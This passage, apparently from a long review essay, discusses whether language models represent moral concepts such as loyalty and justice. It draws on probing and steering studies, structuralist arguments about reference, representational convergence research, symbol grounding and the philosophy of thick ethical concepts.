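A network could pass some of these tests with a single detector for moral content of any kind. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) checked for this in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* by training linear probes for six foundations, including liberty, and comparing the angles between the probes' directions. The study used three small open models from one family, the largest with about 7 billion weights. For each foundation, a language model wrote 40 pairs of sentences, each with a moral sentence and a neutral one of similar length and topic. The study used 32 of the 40 pairs for training.

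The cosines between the six directions would be close to 1 if the models had only a general moral detector, and close to 0 if the directions were unrelated. In the smallest model, they averaged between 0.22 and 0.27, depending on the layer. The cosines between six probes built the same way for non-moral concepts, such as verb tense and topic, averaged 0.013. The moral directions are therefore distinct but have something in common.

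The moral directions may be similar because moral sentences tend to be emotionally charged, and Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the study lacks the comparison that would separate morality from emotion. Directions can also look related because their probes share a contrast set. When the non-moral probes all used the same 40 neutral sentences for contrast, their average cosine rose to 0.53, twice the moral figure, because every direction pointed away from the same sentences.

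The probes also had few training sentences. A probe with 2,049 adjustable numbers can separate 64 sentences in many ways, so its exact direction depends on which sentences it was trained on. Reblitz-Richardson retrained the probes on resampled pairs, and from the seventh layer onwards the new directions had an average cosine above 0.8 with the originals, with one slight exception. The directions are stable enough to show broad patterns, but not to rank cosines that differ by 0.01.

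The study also covered dilemmas. A language model wrote 20 for each pair of foundations, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain, which sets care against authority. Each kind of dilemma got its own probe direction **d**. If **a** and **b** are the directions for the two foundations, and **b′** is the part of **b** at right angles to **a**, rescaled to length 1, then the share of **d** that lies in the plane of the two foundations is

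S = (**d** · **a**)² + (**d** · **b′**)².

S would be 1 if the dilemma direction were just a mixture of the directions for its two foundations. At each dilemma's best layer, S averaged 0.118, about 2.7 times the average of 0.044 for unrelated foundations. A loyalty–fairness dilemma does seem to involve the model's directions for loyalty and fairness, but about 88% of the dilemma direction lies outside them. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that this remainder represents the conflict itself. A simpler explanation, which the study also raises and its measurements don't rule out, is that the dilemmas read like short stories while the training sentences were plain statements.

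### Does fairness go with care, and loyalty with authority?

The psychologists' two families predict that fairness should lie close to care and loyalty close to authority. The second half of this holds up well. Yu and colleagues built directions that contrast one foundation with another and measured how far apart they pushed the Reddit posts. For loyalty and authority the separation was between 0.06 and 0.27 in all 14 models, so posts about the two were hard to tell apart. Their directions were also the most similar of any pair at the two stable layers for which Reblitz-Richardson gives a full set of cosines:

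| Pair of foundations | Cosine, eighth layer | Cosine, last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty and authority | 0.329 | 0.415 |
| Fairness and loyalty | 0.294 | 0.347 |
| Fairness and authority | 0.292 | 0.278 |
| Fairness and care | 0.264 | 0.246 |
| Loyalty and care | 0.250 | 0.226 |

Fairness does not fit the prediction. It was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14 models Yu and colleagues studied. Reblitz-Richardson's cosine similarities suggest the same ordering, though the differences at the eighth layer are tiny.

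Reblitz-Richardson also tested the two families as a whole, with liberty added to care and fairness. At the eighth layer, the average cosine was almost the same within families (0.265) as between them (0.260). The psychologists' division never ranked above fourth among the ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three. Even ranking first would have given a p-value of 0.10, so the test could not have produced a significant result.

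Part of the trouble may be that "fairness" covers two ideas: equality ("everyone gets the same") and proportionality ("everyone gets what they deserve"). Using the revised version of the theory, Abootorabi and colleagues grouped equality with care, and proportionality with loyalty, authority and purity. When they computed directions as differences of averages, cosines within groups were about 0.10 higher than cosines between groups in both models they tested. The gap is small, but it has the sign the theory predicts. A single fairness direction may be an average of the two ideas, and proportionality may well turn up in texts about rules and rank. None of the three studies tests this explanation directly.

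Yu and colleagues attribute the closeness of fairness, loyalty and authority to training that rewards compliance. Fine-tuning may bring the three closer together in some models, but loyalty and authority are nearly merged in the base models too. People often write about loyalty to a country, a commander or a firm, which may explain why networks trained on their text represent loyalty and authority so similarly.

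### Loyalty, or talk of loyalty

These models have organised internal structure that matches human labels better than chance and affects their answers. It is less clear whether that structure is about loyalty, partly because of how researchers build the directions. The standard vignettes show people violating a foundation, so the "loyalty" direction comes largely from scenes of disloyalty. A direction that responds to both a faithful friend and a traitor tracks a topic but does not separate the loyal from the disloyal, as someone who understands the word can. Besides differing in topic, the loyalty scenes were longer than the contrast scenes, at 14.7 words on average against 11.9, and an automatic measure of sentiment rated their wording as more positive.

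If a direction captured loyalty itself, a different set of texts about loyalty should produce much the same direction. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in the largest model with 30 of the original vignettes. The directions from the vignettes and from the machine-written sentences had a cosine of only 0.17 for loyalty and 0.14 for fairness. Unrelated directions in a space of that size would almost always have a cosine much closer to zero, so the directions from the two sets of texts do have something in common. But directions for *different* foundations from the machine-written sentences had an average cosine of 0.41 at a nearby layer. The choice of texts seems to have mattered more than the choice of foundation. This comparison is rough, because five vignettes per foundation give a noisy direction and a shared neutral baseline makes the foundations look more alike. Still, it is hard to reconcile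 with the idea that each model has one clean direction for loyalty.

Steering vectors built for different ethical theories can have nearly the same effect. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and another for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. When they told three models which theory to use, the score for that theory rose and the score for its rival fell. Adding either vector instead changed both scores in much the same way, and the two vectors sometimes produced word-for-word identical answers. Steering can be specific, since the same method did separate an optimistic tone from a pessimistic one. Xu and Sun found that the two ethical vectors mostly encoded the same general instruction to apply some ethical theory, and that the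 part distinguishing them made up only 5% to 8% of each vector's squared length.

A similar check for loyalty would push a model along the loyalty direction and, separately, by the same amount along the authority direction, then compare the resulting loyalty ratings. Yu and colleagues' slopes measure only how each direction changes its own rating. Since loyalty and authority nearly merge in their models, the loyalty direction could be raising a general regard for the group and its leaders. Their vectors may be more specific than Xu and Sun's because they came from scenes rather than from instructions to use a theory, but the slopes cannot show whether they are.

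Even a direction that passed this check could be tracking what people say about loyalty. In all of these experiments, the model receives text and produces text or ratings. The human labels describe posts, not the conduct of the people who wrote them, so the data would not include someone who stood by a friend for thirty years and never mentioned it.

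## Does the structure of a concept space fix what it is about?

Researchers can find directions for loyalty and fairness in a language model because training has arranged its vectors in a particular pattern. Perhaps the pattern is all that meaning requires, and a vector is about loyalty simply because it lies at the right distances from the others. The *emptiness argument* gives a reason to doubt this:

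1. A learned space fixes only relations among its points, such as distances and angles.
2. The same relations hold among the things in many different domains.
3. A space is about one domain rather than another only if something singles that domain out.

Few people would deny that a learned space consists of relations. It is less obvious that the same relations also occur in other domains, but philosophers argued for this long before language models existed. Together, these claims imply that the relations in a space do not, by themselves, make it about anything in particular.

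### Newman's teaspoons and Putnam's permutation

In 1927 Bertrand Russell argued that perception tells us about the structure of the physical world but not about the nature of the things in it. The mathematician Max Newman replied a year later that this would leave us knowing almost nothing, because any collection with enough things in it has any structure you choose.

Suppose a map has n points, with a distance d(a, b) between any two of them. Take any n objects, pair each point a with an object f(a), and define a new "distance" between objects:

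d′(f(a), f(b)) = d(a, b).

The objects now have exactly the structure of the map. Three teaspoons can have the structure of three virtues. Russell accepted the objection.

If the similarity between two virtues is real and the relation between the teaspoons is artificial, something other than structure has to pick out the real relation.

Hilary Putnam later made a similar point about whole languages. Suppose Ruth is loyal and Tom is treacherous. Let π be the permutation that swaps Ruth and Tom and leaves everything else alone. Under a new interpretation, each name refers to π of its usual bearer, and each predicate applies to π(x) exactly when it usually applies to x. "Ruth" now refers to Tom, and "loyal" applies to Tom but not to Ruth. "Ruth is loyal" is still true, because x belongs to a set L exactly when π(x) belongs to π(L). Every other sentence also keeps its truth value. As *Structure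 and Categoricity* (2015) explains, the two interpretations make the same sentences true but give some words different referents.

The natural response is that some interpretations are better than others, perhaps because Ruth, and not Tom, caused people to use the name "Ruth". Putnam called this "just more theory", because if we add a sentence about causes to the language, we can use the same permutation to reinterpret "cause" as well.

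David Lewis objected that a constraint on reference is different from a sentence describing it. If causation ties "Ruth" to Ruth, it does so however anyone interprets the word "causation". This seems right, but it doesn't show that structure alone fixes reference, because the causal tie lies outside the pattern of sentences. If Lewis is wrong, nobody's words have a definite reference, and language models are no worse off than people in this respect.

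### Reflecting the map of "just" and "loyal"

The earlier two-axis map put "just" at (9, 2) and "loyal" at (2, 9). Reflecting it across the line y = x moves every point (a, b) to (b, a), which swaps the two words and keeps every distance the same. The two points are √98 ≈ 9.90 apart. If the map contains only these two points, we can't tell from the distances which point is "just" and which is "loyal".

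Now add "honest" at (8, 5). Its distances from the other two are

to "just": √((8 − 9)² + (5 − 2)²) = √10 ≈ 3.16

to "loyal": √((8 − 2)² + (5 − 9)²) = √52 ≈ 7.21.

If "honest" stays where it is, "just" and "loyal" can no longer swap places, because "just" would then be 7.21 from "honest" instead of 3.16. Reflecting all three points still preserves the distances, but it moves "honest" to (5, 8), so "just" is still closer to it than "loyal" is. Each word now has a set of distances to the other two that neither of them shares.

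Real embedding spaces contain tens of thousands of words, so most words probably have a unique profile. Structure can therefore determine which point has which role within the map.

The structure still doesn't tie the map to the world. Three towns that are 3.16, 7.21 and 9.90 kilometres apart form the same triangle, with the most remote town corresponding to "loyal". Natural matches like this must become rarer as a map grows, and it would be a strange coincidence if some country's towns matched the whole English vocabulary. But Newman's construction works for a map of any size.

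### Meaning as conceptual role

A defender of structure can also question whether meaning requires a domain. In conceptual role semantics, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) defend this view in *Meaning without reference in large language models* and give "justice" as an example of a meaningful word with no discernible referent. People also understand "perpetual motion machine", which could not have a referent.

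Piantadosi and Hill make a similar case for concrete words. If intelligent ants used pheromones as postage stamps, we would recognise the pheromones as stamps from what the ants did with them, such as paying for them and attaching them to letters for delivery. On this view, knowing a concept's role lets someone work out its reference. They treat reference as one optional aspect of that role, which matters for some words and not others.

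Piantadosi and Hill also explain how a model could learn these roles from text. People's concepts shaped what they wrote, so a learner can infer those concepts from the text, much as one can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement. Piantadosi and Hill cite experiments in which a model trained on text recovered the main geometry of colour space, and others in which a few grounded examples let language models align their structure with a real domain.

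This view of "just" is attractive because someone who knows that a just judge refuses bribes and that a just punishment fits the offence knows a good deal about justice, without having met an object called Justice. But even without such an object, "just" applies to some verdicts and not to others, and a person who calls a bought verdict just has made a mistake. We still need to know what connects the word's inferential role to those verdicts. Inferences can't supply the connection, because Putnam's permutation preserves them all. The comparison with the moon suggests that we should look at causes as well as pattern, since measurements of the moon are evidence about gravity because gravity helped produce them.

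Distances also capture conceptual roles poorly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that conceptual role semantics traditionally requires sensitivity to how concepts combine and what follows from them. "Ruth is a loyal knight" implies "Ruth is a knight", but not the reverse, whereas the cosine between two vectors is the same in both directions. A language model computes much more than cosines and may well track such inferences, but if it does, its processing matters as well as the structure of its concept space.

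### When do two minds share a concept?

If a concept is a position in a space, two people share it only if their positions correspond. Fodor and Lepore argued in the 1990s that Churchland's theory, known as state-space semantics, could not explain when positions correspond. No two brains are wired alike, so their spaces have different dimensions. To compare my position for "loyal" with yours, we would first need to know that our dimensions stand for the same things. Whether they do is itself a question about sameness of meaning, which the theory was supposed to explain.

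Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell replied in *Content and cluster analysis* (2000) that we should compare distances instead of dimensions. They present the same items to two networks, list the distances between every pair of activation vectors in each network, and correlate the two lists. Suppose the three distances among "just", "honest" and "loyal" are 3.16, 7.21 and 9.90 in one network, and 1.5, 3.8 and 4.9 in another with more units. The correlation is 0.996, although the networks have no dimensions in common. Laakso and Cottrell found that networks trained on the same sorting task developed similar structures even when they had different numbers of hidden units and different input encodings.

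This is a good answer to the objection that spaces with different dimensions cannot be compared, but it explains shared content less well. The experimenters line up the lists using their own knowledge of which activation belongs to which item. The three towns would also get a perfect score of 1 against the three virtues.

### Do models converge on one geometry?

Researchers now make the same kind of comparison between much larger networks. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that different networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. They found that stronger language models represented data more similarly to vision models, even when neither had learned from paired images and text.

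Their explanation starts from how often events occur together. For events a and b, the pointwise mutual information is

PMI(a, b) = log( P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)) ).

Suppose one event has a probability of 1%, another has a probability of 2%, and they occur together 0.1% of the time. That is five times the rate expected if they were independent, so their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log 5 ≈ 1.61. Certain training methods push the inner products of vectors towards PMI values. If words and pictures each recorded every event exactly once, ideal learners trained on either would learn the same geometry, apart from a rotation.

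The condition is unrealistic. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) object in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that plenty of writing does not record observations. A picture also has many possible captions. A photograph of a man beside a hospital bed might be captioned "a loyal friend" or "visiting hours".

The main evidence came from counting shared neighbours. The researchers took 1,024 images with captions, found the ten nearest neighbours of each image in a vision model and of each caption in a language model, and calculated the share that matched:

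s = (1/nk) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)|,

where n is the number of pairs, k is the number of neighbours, and N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the neighbours of item i in the two models.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with more candidates. For one pair of models, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million. For example, a caption's nearest neighbours might describe the same model of car, while the photograph's nearest neighbours might show cars in the same pose. The score stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of candidates, so the models seem to share a coarse arrangement. The upward trend that Huh and colleagues reported also levelled off for recent language models on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

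Longer captions closed only part of the gap. Koepke and colleagues compared vision and language models using a descendant of Laakso and Cottrell's method that correlates the rank order of distances. Agreement between the two kinds of model reached only 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models, and it stopped improving at caption lengths of 100 to 250 words.

Size can inflate similarity scores too. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that wider models can look more alike by chance, and that deeper models give researchers more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairings between images and captions and recorded the scores that remained. If τ is a threshold that shuffled data rarely exceeds, the corrected score is

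max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 ),

so a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14.

The correction greatly weakened the evidence for a shared overall geometry. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the two models' full tables of similarities. The correlation between its scores and language-model capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree about which items are neighbours but not about how far apart they are.

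Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction may have removed a real trend. For one family of language models, correcting the best score over all layers turned a positive trend of 0.68 into a negative one of −0.85. When they compared a fixed layer, either the middle or the last, the trend kept its direction. They also attribute at least part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues found to the finer scale of the test. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

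*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA similarity score of 0.864 for untrained language models and only 0.612 for trained ones. Networks of similar design can apparently respond similarly to the same inputs before they have learned anything, so a high score doesn't show that they have discovered the same facts.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but acknowledges that similarity measures disagree. Some shared structure is hard to deny, but the evidence for a single detailed geometry is much weaker. These tests of images and captions also provide little evidence about whether models agree on fine distinctions between virtues.

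### Translation without a dictionary

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used shared structure to translate vectors from one text-embedding model into the space of another without paired examples. They typically gave their method, vec2vec, one model's vectors for a million passages and the other model's vectors for a million different passages.

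Vec2vec learns to map both sets into a common space and back out. Training rewards translations that another network cannot distinguish from genuine vectors, that return close to their starting point after a round trip, and that preserve the similarities between passages. When the researchers removed the reward for preserving similarities, accuracy for the pair of models they tested fell from 91% to zero.

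The tests covered 20 combinations of source and target model, in batches of 8,192 passages. The translated vector was closer to the correct target than to any other 82% to 100% of the time, and average cosine similarity ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. Without translation, vectors from models built on different base networks almost never matched. Translation was much less reliable on medical records, where accuracy ranged from 1% to 100%. It was also much less reliable to or from CLIP, a model trained partly on images, where accuracy ranged from 0% to 72%.

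This is impressive evidence that structure can determine which point has which role. It works like adding "honest" to the map, but with thousands of points whose relations rule out most wrong matches.

Jha and colleagues recovered information from private emails, given only the emails' vectors from a model they treated as unknown. They could do this because they had access to a second model and could see which texts produced which vectors in its space. If they had not known what either set of vectors stood for, vec2vec would still have translated one set into the other, but they would not have known what the translated vectors meant.

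### Does alignment give a model reference?

The computer scientist Anders Søgaard has argued that aligning a space for words with a space for images can connect words to the world. Words that people use together, such as "mountain", "trail" and "camping", tend to refer to things that people encounter together. If the two spaces have the same shape, a machine could learn a mapping between them and use it to match expressions with pictures of what they refer to.

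Ramidi and Scharp apply this idea to Bender and Koller's octopus. They suppose that the octopus has a camera and builds a space from its images. It can then try many ways of mapping the image space onto the islanders' words. If it already knows what the vectors in one of the spaces refer to, they say, it might eventually produce an image of a coconut without ever having seen one. The alignment passes reference from one space to another but does not create it. The camera helps because light from real objects reaches it.

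Eichholtz, in *How AI Will Not Learn Reference*, criticises Søgaard's proposal more broadly. He argues that the methods for aligning the spaces introduce "semantic contamination", so the system does not learn reference for itself. For instance, a list of matched words and pictures would already contain part of the answer. He also argues that a match in shape is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, and that such a system would still lack the historical and normative relations that many philosophers think reference requires. Newman's construction shows that a match in shape is not sufficient. Whether reference needs a particular history is more controversial, but structure would not be sufficient even without that requirement.

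Ramidi and Scharp don't rely on structure alone either. Their *Representational Alignment Hypothesis* states only that embeddings of different languages and kinds of data share a common structure. They attribute this structure to people experiencing the world and then creating texts and images that reflect it. On their account, a model's words have meaning because the right patterns arose from the right causes. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) likewise treats relations between words as a means by which a model could inherit reference from human practice, not as a substitute for reference.

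Both accounts are compatible with the emptiness argument, which concerns structure by itself. Ramidi and Scharp also reject the idea that shared structure reveals the fundamental nature of reality. For example, "dragon" occupies a similar place in English and Portuguese embeddings, though dragons don't exist. They add that many theorists deny that moral words such as "good" describe the world at all, so finding "just" in a similar place across models would not prove that justice is part of the world's basic structure.

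Even when a representation has the right causes, it can be unclear which of them it is about. Landau and Keren (2026) discuss Fodor's *disjunction problem* in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. If poor light makes a horse trigger the state that dogs normally trigger, why does that state represent dogs, and not dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light? Similarly, suppose a model's "loyal" vector responds both to faithful friends and to flatterers who pass for them. It might represent loyalty and be wrong about the flatterers, or it might represent *seeming* loyal and be right about both. A second model that responded in the same way would align with it perfectly, but that would not show which of the two the vector represents.

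Structure may still greatly reduce the number of outside connections a learner needs. Ramidi and Scharp describe an experiment by Aho and colleagues in which a simulated learner matched two new words to two new images by comparing their similarities to concepts it already knew. It chose correctly about 80% of the time when it had about 21 links between words and images, and about 90% of the time when it had 83. Guessing would give 50%. However, "loyal" may gain less from links to images, because neighbours such as "faithful" are just as hard to photograph.

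## What it would take to ground abstract and evaluative words

People can't see or hear loyalty directly, but they might learn "loyal" from a definition made of words for things they can see and hear. Harnad based his solution to the symbol grounding problem on this idea. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains that he began with two kinds of sensory representation. An *iconic* representation is an analogue of the pattern an object produces on the senses, such as the outline of a horse on the retina. It lets a system tell one pattern from another. A *categorical* representation keeps only the features that set a category apart, so the system can identify the object as a horse.

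A learner can attach the word "horse" to the categorical representation, though neither representation is itself a symbol. Someone who has learned "horse" and "stripes" this way can learn "zebra" from the definition "a horse with stripes". Harnad expected neural networks to learn the categories and a symbol system to combine their names.

### How many words need the senses?

In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, Harnad's group (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, 2014) measured how much of a dictionary can be defined from words already known. They drew an arrow from every defining word to the word it defines. A word is *definable* from a set of known words if each word in its definition is either in the set or definable from it. A *grounding set* is a set from which every other word in the dictionary is definable.

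If a dictionary defines "loyal" as "faithful", "faithful" as "steadfast", and "steadfast" as "loyal", someone who learns any one of the three words by other means can work out the other two. A grounding set therefore needs at least one word from every such circle of definitions.

To find the smallest grounding set, the researchers first removed all words that define no other word, and repeated this until no such words were left. They call the remaining words, about a tenth of each dictionary, its kernel. They then searched the kernel for the smallest set of words that breaks every circle of definitions.

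| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest grounding set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

About 1.3% to 1.5% of the words would be enough, though the sets for the two larger dictionaries are only close to the smallest possible. Each dictionary has a vast number of different smallest sets, so there is no single list of basic words.

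These numbers are probably too optimistic, because the analysis used only the first meaning of each word and ignored grammar. It would treat "standing by a friend at a cost to oneself" and "standing by oneself at a cost to a friend" as the same definition. It also assumes that anyone who knows the words in a definition can learn the defined word from it, but Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues claim only that this is possible in principle.

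The smallest sets also include words for things one can't point at. In the two smaller dictionaries, most of the words in these sets came from the kernel's densely connected core, and they were less concrete than core words chosen at random. A learner could start with a larger, more concrete set instead, but the small size of these sets doesn't show that a few hundred sensory words would be enough.

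### Trying to define "loyal"

Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues use "Schadenfreude" to illustrate how definition is meant to work. The word means feeling glee at another's misfortune. A teacher can explain "glee" by pointing to people who look and act gleeful and have reason to be, and can explain "misfortune" with examples or further definitions.

We might define "loyal" as "standing by a friend when it means losing something, because of the friendship". The first part is fairly easy to ground in observation. A learner can see friends share meals and seek each other's company, and can see people lose money or sleep. "Standing by" someone often involves staying near them and helping, which the learner can also see.

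The phrase "because of the friendship" is harder to ground. Suppose two men sit up all night at the same hospital bed, one out of friendship and the other because he hopes to inherit. A camera would record much the same scene for both. The men differ in what they would do if the patient changed the will, and nobody can point at that. A learner could still infer motives from how people behave over time, so this step may be difficult but not impossible.

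The definition also covers doubtful cases. Someone who helps a friend hide a stolen car is standing by the friend at some risk to themselves, and people may disagree about whether this is loyalty or only complicity. We could add "when the friend deserves it", but "deserves" is another evaluative word, and defining it is likely to require "right", "fair" and "just". A teacher can correct the learner's guesses, as with "horse", but then the teacher's own verdicts set the standard. Someone who wrongly calls a mushroom edible may get a stomach ache whatever the teacher thinks, but no such reaction corrects someone who wrongly calls the accomplice loyal.

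### Do the senses connect words to the world?

Coelho Mollo and Millière object that Harnad's solution fails even for "horse", because it connects one representation to another and leaves the connection to the world unexplained. Appealing to the resemblance between iconic representations and their objects would not be enough, because a portrait of one identical twin resembles the other twin just as well. We would still need to know how resemblance makes one thing be about another.

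Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate the objection with an imaginary brain implant, the *sensorigraph*, which records everything a person perceives and every movement they make. Millions of people wear one from birth, and a network learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. Its representations of words would be richly connected to sights, sounds and movements, but like a language model, it would have learned only from data that people produced through their own interactions with the world. They conclude that sensory links are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, though they acknowledge that the recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does.

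This is a good objection to the idea that links between internal states are enough. It is less damaging to Harnad's full proposal, which requires the system itself to pick out the things its symbols refer to. A robot that uses its own camera to tell horses from cows is in causal contact with horses, but we would still have to explain why its "horse" state is about horses rather than horse-shaped patterns of light. With "loyal", even the causal contact is indirect, since it runs through what people do and say over months or years.

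### What text supplies without the senses

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares ratings of about 4,400 English words by people and by four language models to find out how much language alone can provide. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and 3,500 participants. Seven of the rated dimensions, such as how good or bad a word's meaning is and how easy it is to imagine, were not tied to a particular sense or movement. Six were sensory, and five concerned movements of parts of the body. The models got almost the same instructions as the people, but were asked how far "human beings" experience something, because they kept answering that they had no body.

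The researchers then tested whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other. The table counts the comparisons in which they found no evidence that the model agreed less. Two of the models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM, had been pretrained only on text.

| Kind of dimension | All four models | The two text-only models |
|---|---|---|
| Not sensory or motor | 16 of 28 | 6 of 14 |
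| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 0 of 12 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 | 0 of 10 |

GPT-3.5's ratings of whether a word's meaning is good or bad correlated at 0.90 with the human averages. This matters for "loyal" because it means text can teach a model a great deal about what people approve of. But a rating describes how people respond to a word, and a model can get it right without responding that way itself.

These models date from 2023, but newer ones have a different problem with abstract words. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, gave 21 models a list of 293 abstract nouns and asked what properties, situations or associations came to mind. They sorted the answers into four categories: senses and movement, inner states and emotions, social life, and verbal association. They then calculated the share of each word's answers that fell in each category, and correlated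 the models' shares with those from an earlier study of people. The best model's average correlation was about 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. The models gave more verbal associations than people did and mentioned fewer emotions and inner states.

The gap shrank when models rated nouns on 14 named dimensions, including emotion and morality. The best model then reached 0.76, against about 0.89 for people. Models seem to encode the link between justice and feelings, but are less likely to mention feelings unprompted. The 0.97 figure for people is somewhat high because it compares group averages, and a single person would score lower. But the models resembled each other more than they resembled people, so noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

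### How a network connects a word to a scene

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, studied how such connections form. They trained small networks from scratch on transcripts that record conversations with young children and describe what was happening at the time. Each word had two separate tokens, one for scene descriptions and one for speech, so the networks had to learn the connection between "book" in a scene description and "book" in a conversation.

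The test used 100 common nouns. For example, the scene might describe a child asking for a new book, after which the child says "I love this" and the network predicts the next word. To measure how much the right scene helps, the researchers averaged

log( P(spoken word | matching scene) / P(spoken word | different scene) ).

If a network gives "book" a probability of 20% after a scene with a book and 2% after a scene with a toy, the difference in log probability is ln 10 ≈ 2.30.

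The average rose during training in Transformers, the design behind most language models, and in the newer Mamba-2, but hardly at all in the older LSTM. In the Transformers, the connection depended on certain attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens. Switching these heads off late in training raised the average surprisal of the correct word, −log P, from 4.77 to 5.62. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads barely changed it (4.76).

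Wu and colleagues call this symbol grounding, but they accept that the transcript experiments can also be seen as *symbol binding*, in which symbols are connected to other symbols. The scene tokens are themselves words that a transcriber chose. When photographs replaced the descriptions, the network did receive input from outside language, and the effect was somewhat weaker but still clear.

"Loyal" would be harder to test in this way, because anyone who wrote it down would already have made the judgment that the network is supposed to learn. A transcriber can write "book", and someone watching the two men at the hospital bed could write "sits" and "waits", without judging anyone. Lacking a sense of smell, though, probably hinders a model less in learning "loyal" than in learning "flower".

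### Is "just" a thick concept?

"Loyal" is hard to ground partly because it both describes and evaluates. The philosopher Bernard Williams called such concepts *thick* in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that Williams thought the world guides how we use a thick concept, and that using one also guides action. If Ruth sold her friend's secrets, we can't truthfully call her loyal, however much we like her. And if leaving would be disloyal, that is often a reason to stay. *Thin* concepts such as "good" and "wrong" mainly evaluate, and describe little.

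"Just" is harder to classify. Samuel Scheffler listed it among concepts that have more descriptive content than "good" but less than "cruel", and suggested that thickness might be a matter of degree. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka's analysis shows why. On their view, to call a distribution just is to say that it is good and has certain properties, as a distribution, that make any distribution with them good. The word's meaning does not specify which properties those are.

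Suppose two workers earn 12 coins together, and one worked twice as long as the other. One person thinks a 6–6 split is just because the shares are equal, and another prefers 8–4 because it matches the hours. They mean the same thing by "just" but disagree about what makes a distribution good. (The Moral Twin Earth thought experiment extends this kind of disagreement to whole communities.) On this analysis "just" is thick, but its descriptive content is little more than the topic of who gets what.

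### Can the description be separated from the evaluation?

John McDowell argued that the meaning of "loyal" can't be separated into a description and approval. If it could, an outsider who did not understand why a community admires loyalty could learn the description alone and use it to predict which new acts the community would call loyal. McDowell thought this was impossible, because the acts may have nothing in common that someone could recognise without understanding the community's values.

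Elstein and Hurka think the two parts are separate, but they can accept much of this. On their analysis, an outsider who knows that "just" applies to distributions cannot tell which ones it applies to without also knowing which properties people think make a distribution good.

Pekka Väyrynen takes a third view, that when people use a thick word, the approval is usually part of the background and not part of what makes the sentence true. A detective can call a gangster's driver loyal and wish he were less so. But it sounds odd to say "It was loyal of her to visit him, and not good in any way". Väyrynen can explain this by saying that people normally take the approval for granted, whereas on the more common view the second half contradicts the first.

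Suppose a vector tracks only the descriptive side of "loyal". If the approval is only part of the background, the vector might pick out exactly the loyal acts, missing only the approval. If Elstein and Hurka are right about "just", a purely descriptive vector could pick out distributions but not tell which were just. If McDowell is right, a descriptive vector might match every past use of "loyal" and still misclassify new cases.

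A language model is an unusual outsider, though, because it has learned from many sentences in which people praise or condemn. If it predicts well how people will apply "loyal" to new cases, that would not refute McDowell, because its predictions may rely on the values those sentences express. In that case, its vector for "loyal" would not be purely descriptive.

Some evidence suggests that models process the two sides partly separately. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) tested 14 models on 227 pairs of phrases. The phrases in a pair differed by a moral standard (comforting or mocking a crying child), by another norm such as manners or prudence, or only in a descriptive quality. In each model, they had found ten attention heads that changed its moral answers. These heads contributed as much to verdicts about the other norms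 as to moral verdicts when the prompt contained the word "morally", and slightly more to verdicts about the other norms when it didn't.

The models could still tell the standards apart. In 81% to 92% of prompts asking what a phrase was "a matter of", they favoured the standard that human annotators had chosen. In seven of the eight models tested, interfering with the direction for moral words weakened moral verdicts by only 2% to 11%. So the models seem to produce different kinds of verdict in much the same way, while information about the standard has a small effect of its own. This fits the idea of separate parts, but the difference between morals and manners is much coarser than the description in "loyal".

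The evaluative part may not be purely moral either. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) wrote 68 sentences in which moral goodness and good grammar varied independently. People's ratings of the two correlated at only 0.05, but those of one Qwen2.5 model correlated at 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model rated the grammar of a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop at −3.77. The effect on grammar appeared mainly in open models, but morality also affected some closed models' ratings of economic value. Intervening on the models' moral direction corrected the confusion. A direction that seems to represent moral approval of loyalty could therefore also influence judgments unrelated to morality.

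### Does understanding "just" require caring about justice?

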